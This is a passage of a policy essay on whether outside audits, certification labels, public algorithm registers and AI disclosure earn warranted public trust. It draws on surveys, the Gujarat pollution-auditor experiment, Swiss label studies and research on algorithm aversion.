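David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already works with outside evaluators and would find compulsory testing easier than a newcomer would. But the plan would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, and the waiting period would apply to the companies with the strongest models. Legislators could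 address much of the objection by exempting small developers and letting a public body, rather than the companies, decide who qualifies as an auditor.

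## Whether oversight makes people trust AI

The companies that signed the White House accord expect outside auditors to reassure the public as well as find faults. Mark Zuckerberg says the companies drafted their commitments because the American people and the companies' customers need to know that the technology works as intended, according to a Danish report, B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had to make "confident safety cases and claims, so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal*. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

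The NTIA, a US government agency, also expects in *market development* that more reliable information will make it easier to build public trust in AI and in AI certifications. In *AI Auditing*, the legal scholars Farley and Lansang (2025) hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which laws require more audits, the public learns to value them, and the technology improves.

All of these predictions assume four steps. An audit finds something out, the public hears of it, people believe the auditor, and they adjust their trust in the system. The evidence for these steps is uneven:

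| Step | How it can fail | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds something out | The auditor checks paperwork, or lacks access | Good for auditors with access and independence |
| The public hears of it | Nobody publishes the result, or few people read it | Very little |
| People believe the auditor | They distrust whoever issued or paid for the audit | Some, from small experiments |
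| People adjust their trust | Trust rises for good and bad systems alike | Good for a modest rise after good news, thin for bad news |

Most experiments test only the last step. Researchers give each participant a label or an explanation, so they cannot learn whether people would notice it in ordinary life.

### Trust and warranted trust

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who do not. She thinks that more trust is the wrong goal. To decide whom to trust, people need evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. In one of her examples, parents trust a schoolteacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus.

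Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable a system or institution is. A nurse who relied on the original Epic sepsis alarm to catch every case would have trusted it too much, because it missed two thirds of cases in Michigan. A good audit would have lowered her trust. In the doctoral dissertation *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski applies this idea to AI and aims to bring both trust and distrust to the level a system deserves.

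Companies and governments usually want people to use AI, so a rise in trust is a success for them whether or not it is warranted. Most of the surveys and experiments measure only whether trust rose.

### What people say they want

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of Melbourne working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems (39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones), and 70% thought regulation was necessary. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with some form of assurance, such as human oversight, monitoring of its reliability or independent verification. KPMG sells assurance services, so it benefits from this last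 result.

Americans have become more worried about AI. Farley and Lansang cite a Pew Research Center survey, published in 2022, in which 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% were, and about three quarters of respondents said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text.

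These answers are a poor guide to behaviour. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly, so many must use systems they are not willing to trust. O'Neill observed long before chatbots that people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often keep relying on it every day, sometimes because they have no real alternative.

The questions are also easy to agree with. Hardly anyone has a reason to say that an independent check would make them less trusting, and respondents don't have to do anything beyond answering. A real user has to find the audit, understand it and perhaps give up a convenient product because of it.

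People can also be wrong about what they know. The certification company Amtivo asked people how familiar they were with various trust marks, three of which it had invented. Of those who were "very confident" that they could spot a fake mark, 33% claimed to know at least one of the invented ones, compared with 10% of those who were not at all confident. Surveys can therefore overstate both the demand for labels and people's ability to use them.

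### Checking as a ritual

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) makes the classic argument against relying on audits. Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, was writing about Britain, where audits had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental protection.

He argues that auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, so they examine its own system of controls. The organisation learns which records the auditors want and produces them. Its real work may then continue as before, or staff may reshape it to make it easier to audit. Either way, outsiders are reassured because an audit took place. If a scandal later exposes a failure, people usually demand more audits, which can have the same weakness.

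Parts of AI auditing fit this description. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended. In New York, one auditor of hiring software used scores from a random number function. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed tools that governments and international bodies recommend for making AI fair or explainable. It found that some used measurements in unsuitable settings, and warned that such tools can create "a false sense of confidence".

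Defenders of auditing reply that audits become rituals under particular conditions, which governments can change. Power explains how auditing can become empty, but he does not measure how often it does. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) comes closer. It reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although the true level was often above it.

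For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. All the plants were under the same legal requirement to hold an audit, so the better results came from changing how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

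This is strong evidence for the independence rules that the accord lacks. It is weaker evidence that such rules would be enough for AI, because instruments can measure pollution but not the risk that a model has a hidden goal.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies not covered by the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The named companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison suggests that public criticism helped make the programs more reliable,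 whether or not it made anyone trust them.

### Whether the public hears of an audit

Some audit results never reach the public. The accord sends the auditor's report to a committee of the company's board. The US government also kept a framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which AI policy advocates sent to President Trump in September, asks him to publish the framework. Until people can read the rules of such a review, they have to decide whether to trust the government's word.

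In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms, where residents can look up what a system does, which data it uses and how staff supervise it. A register can help a journalist or a lawyer discover that a system exists, which is often the hardest part of investigating it.

A register can also mislead. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check described the model favourably, but the live pilot later contradicted that description. A resident who had relied on the entry would have trusted the model too much. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argue in *Dutch Comfort* (2022) that listing systems in registers is a weak substitute for governing them. O'Neill makes the related point that transparency ends secrecy but does not stop people from deceiving others with what they publish.

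Few ordinary people are likely to read a register or an audit report. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped its privacy policy. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students did not mention noticing this. An audit report takes just as much patience to read, and its readers have less at stake than someone about to sign a contract.

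Most people will hear of an audit through someone else, such as a journalist, a union or a patients' group. Amsterdam published a lot about Smart Check, but the story reached a wide audience only after reporters had spent months on it. Researchers have not shown that registers raise or lower the public's trust. Counting a register's visitors would not settle the question, since it may work mainly through a few expert readers.

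### Whether people believe the auditor

People who see a label on an AI system still have to decide whether to trust whoever issued it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to participants' trust, but did increase it among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted someone to verify the system more than anything else, but they understood verification seals less well than any other kind.

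*Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* describes a similar result from an experiment with 180 people. They found an employer less attractive when it used AI instead of human interviewers to conduct job interviews, partly because the procedure seemed less fair. Whether a certificate helped depended on how trustworthy they thought it was.

Both findings are limited because researchers can randomly assign who sees a seal but not who trusts the institution that issued it. People who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general, or know more about the subject. Creating a respected certifier might therefore persuade fewer people than these results suggest.

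Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. The interviewees wanted to know who had awarded a label and how, and they wanted auditors without financial ties to the companies they audit. They also worried about having too many labels, and one complained that organic food already had about 20.

By that standard the accord made a poor start. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, so the head of an audited company helped write the terms of the audit. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, responded that "you cannot trust tech billionaires to self-police and write the rules". Khanna (2026) compared the arrangement to airlines certifying their own planes. That is too harsh in one respect, because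 the accord requires an outside auditor, but the company can choose that auditor, and people who share Khanna's view are unlikely to find the result convincing.

Auditors have a reason to want stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece from Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by competitors who do the work badly. If the public cannot tell the two apart, a few worthless audits can damage confidence in all audits.

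### How much a label changes

Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample representative by age and sex. Participants each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it. Then they read about a certification label and rated the same two systems again, knowing that both had earned the label.

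| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The certification label increased trust more where the stakes were higher, but people still trusted a certified system for medicine, hiring or loans less than an uncertified one for music or travel.

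The paper describes the effects as small to medium, with standardised sizes between 0.27 and 0.51. A standardised effect is the average change divided by a measure of how much people differ. The largest, 0.51, is 9.1 points divided by 17.9, the spread of the individual changes. Dividing instead by 30.8, the spread of the original trust ratings, gives about 0.30, which is the better figure to compare with experiments in which different people see different versions.

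Even these changes may overstate the label's effect. Participants rated the same systems twice, with only the label added the second time, so many could guess what the researchers were testing. No comparison group gave a second rating without a label. The share of people who say a label would influence them is also a poor guide to how much it would. Seventy-one per cent of participants said that a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, but trust rose by an average of less than ten points.

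The label is a real one for digital services, based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running. Some interviewees noticed that the label gave no measure of accuracy, and they warned of "blind trust". A sepsis alarm that ran without interruption and protected patients' data could meet many of the criteria while missing most cases of sepsis.

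Labels may also matter less once people have used a system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of an academic study, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Certification made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but both effects weakened as they used the system. That is reassuring for tools whose mistakes users can see. Someone who applies for a single loan or job can't learn from repeated use, so an undeserved label could mislead applicants for much longer.

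### Explanations and disclosure

Governments can also try to earn trust by explaining a decision. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared two kinds of openness. Accessibility means that outsiders can examine the algorithm, and explainability means that the person receives the reasons for the decision. Participants read about an invented case of either a refused visa or suspected welfare fraud.

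An explanation increased trust more than access to the algorithm did. It also somewhat increased trust in the official who made the decision. But the effects differed between the two cases, so an explanation that increases trust in a visa decision may not do so when the authorities suspect someone of fraud. Because access had a weaker effect, registers and published code look less promising as a direct way to win public trust.

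An explanation can also raise trust without justifying it, because a company can choose the most reassuring of several accurate explanations, as with the refused phone contract.

Disclosing the use of AI can lower trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a company fell by 18% when it disclosed AI use in its advertising, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed using AI fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as adding that a person had reviewed the work, did not remove the effect. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

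Most Americans told Pew that they want to know when someone has used AI, yet in the experiments people thought less of those who disclosed it. The experiments cannot show whether this loss of trust was warranted, because that depends on how well the AI did the work. But it is a reason a company might prefer not to disclose its use of AI. Schilke and Reimann also found, however, that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose their use of AI first if auditors are likely to discover it.

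### Good systems, bad systems and bad news

The systems in the Swiss survey were imaginary, so respondents couldn't know whether they worked, but the label still raised trust. Until people have some experience of a system, a label will probably raise their trust in a bad one as much as in a good one. Labels can therefore help them tell good systems from bad only if auditors refuse to certify the bad ones.

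Suppose a market has 100 AI systems, of which 80 are reliable enough for their task and 20 are not. Three auditors examine all of them:

| Auditor | Reliable systems certified | Unreliable systems certified | Share of certified systems that are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 97% |
| Lenient | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 88% |
| Certifies everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |

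Without labels, a buyer who picks a system at random has an 80% chance of getting a reliable one. The strict auditor's label justifies much more confidence than that, and the last auditor's label justifies no extra confidence. But the three labels may look identical, and a buyer who reacts like the people in the Swiss survey will trust all three equally. Buyers could tell the labels apart only if auditors published how many systems failed.

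Labels are badly suited to reporting failure, because a company whose system fails an audit goes without one. Buyers can't tell whether a system without a label failed its audit or never had one. Job applicants in New York face the same uncertainty.

People can evidently act on bad news if it is short and displayed where they make their choice. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene inspection grades in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that customers responded to the grades and that inspection scores rose. They also reported fewer hospital stays for food-borne illness, but a 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues attributed that fall to other causes, and higher scores alone do not prove that the food became safer.

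Bad news about AI can also lower trust too far. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, including its mistakes. Those participants were then less willing to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform, and many preferred a human forecaster even after seeing the model outperform the human.

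An audit that reports only a system's errors makes this reaction more likely. An auditor can reduce the risk by also reporting the error rate of the people who would otherwise do the work, as Amsterdam did for its caseworkers. A resident who learned only that the model was biased might have trusted the caseworkers more, although they were biased too.
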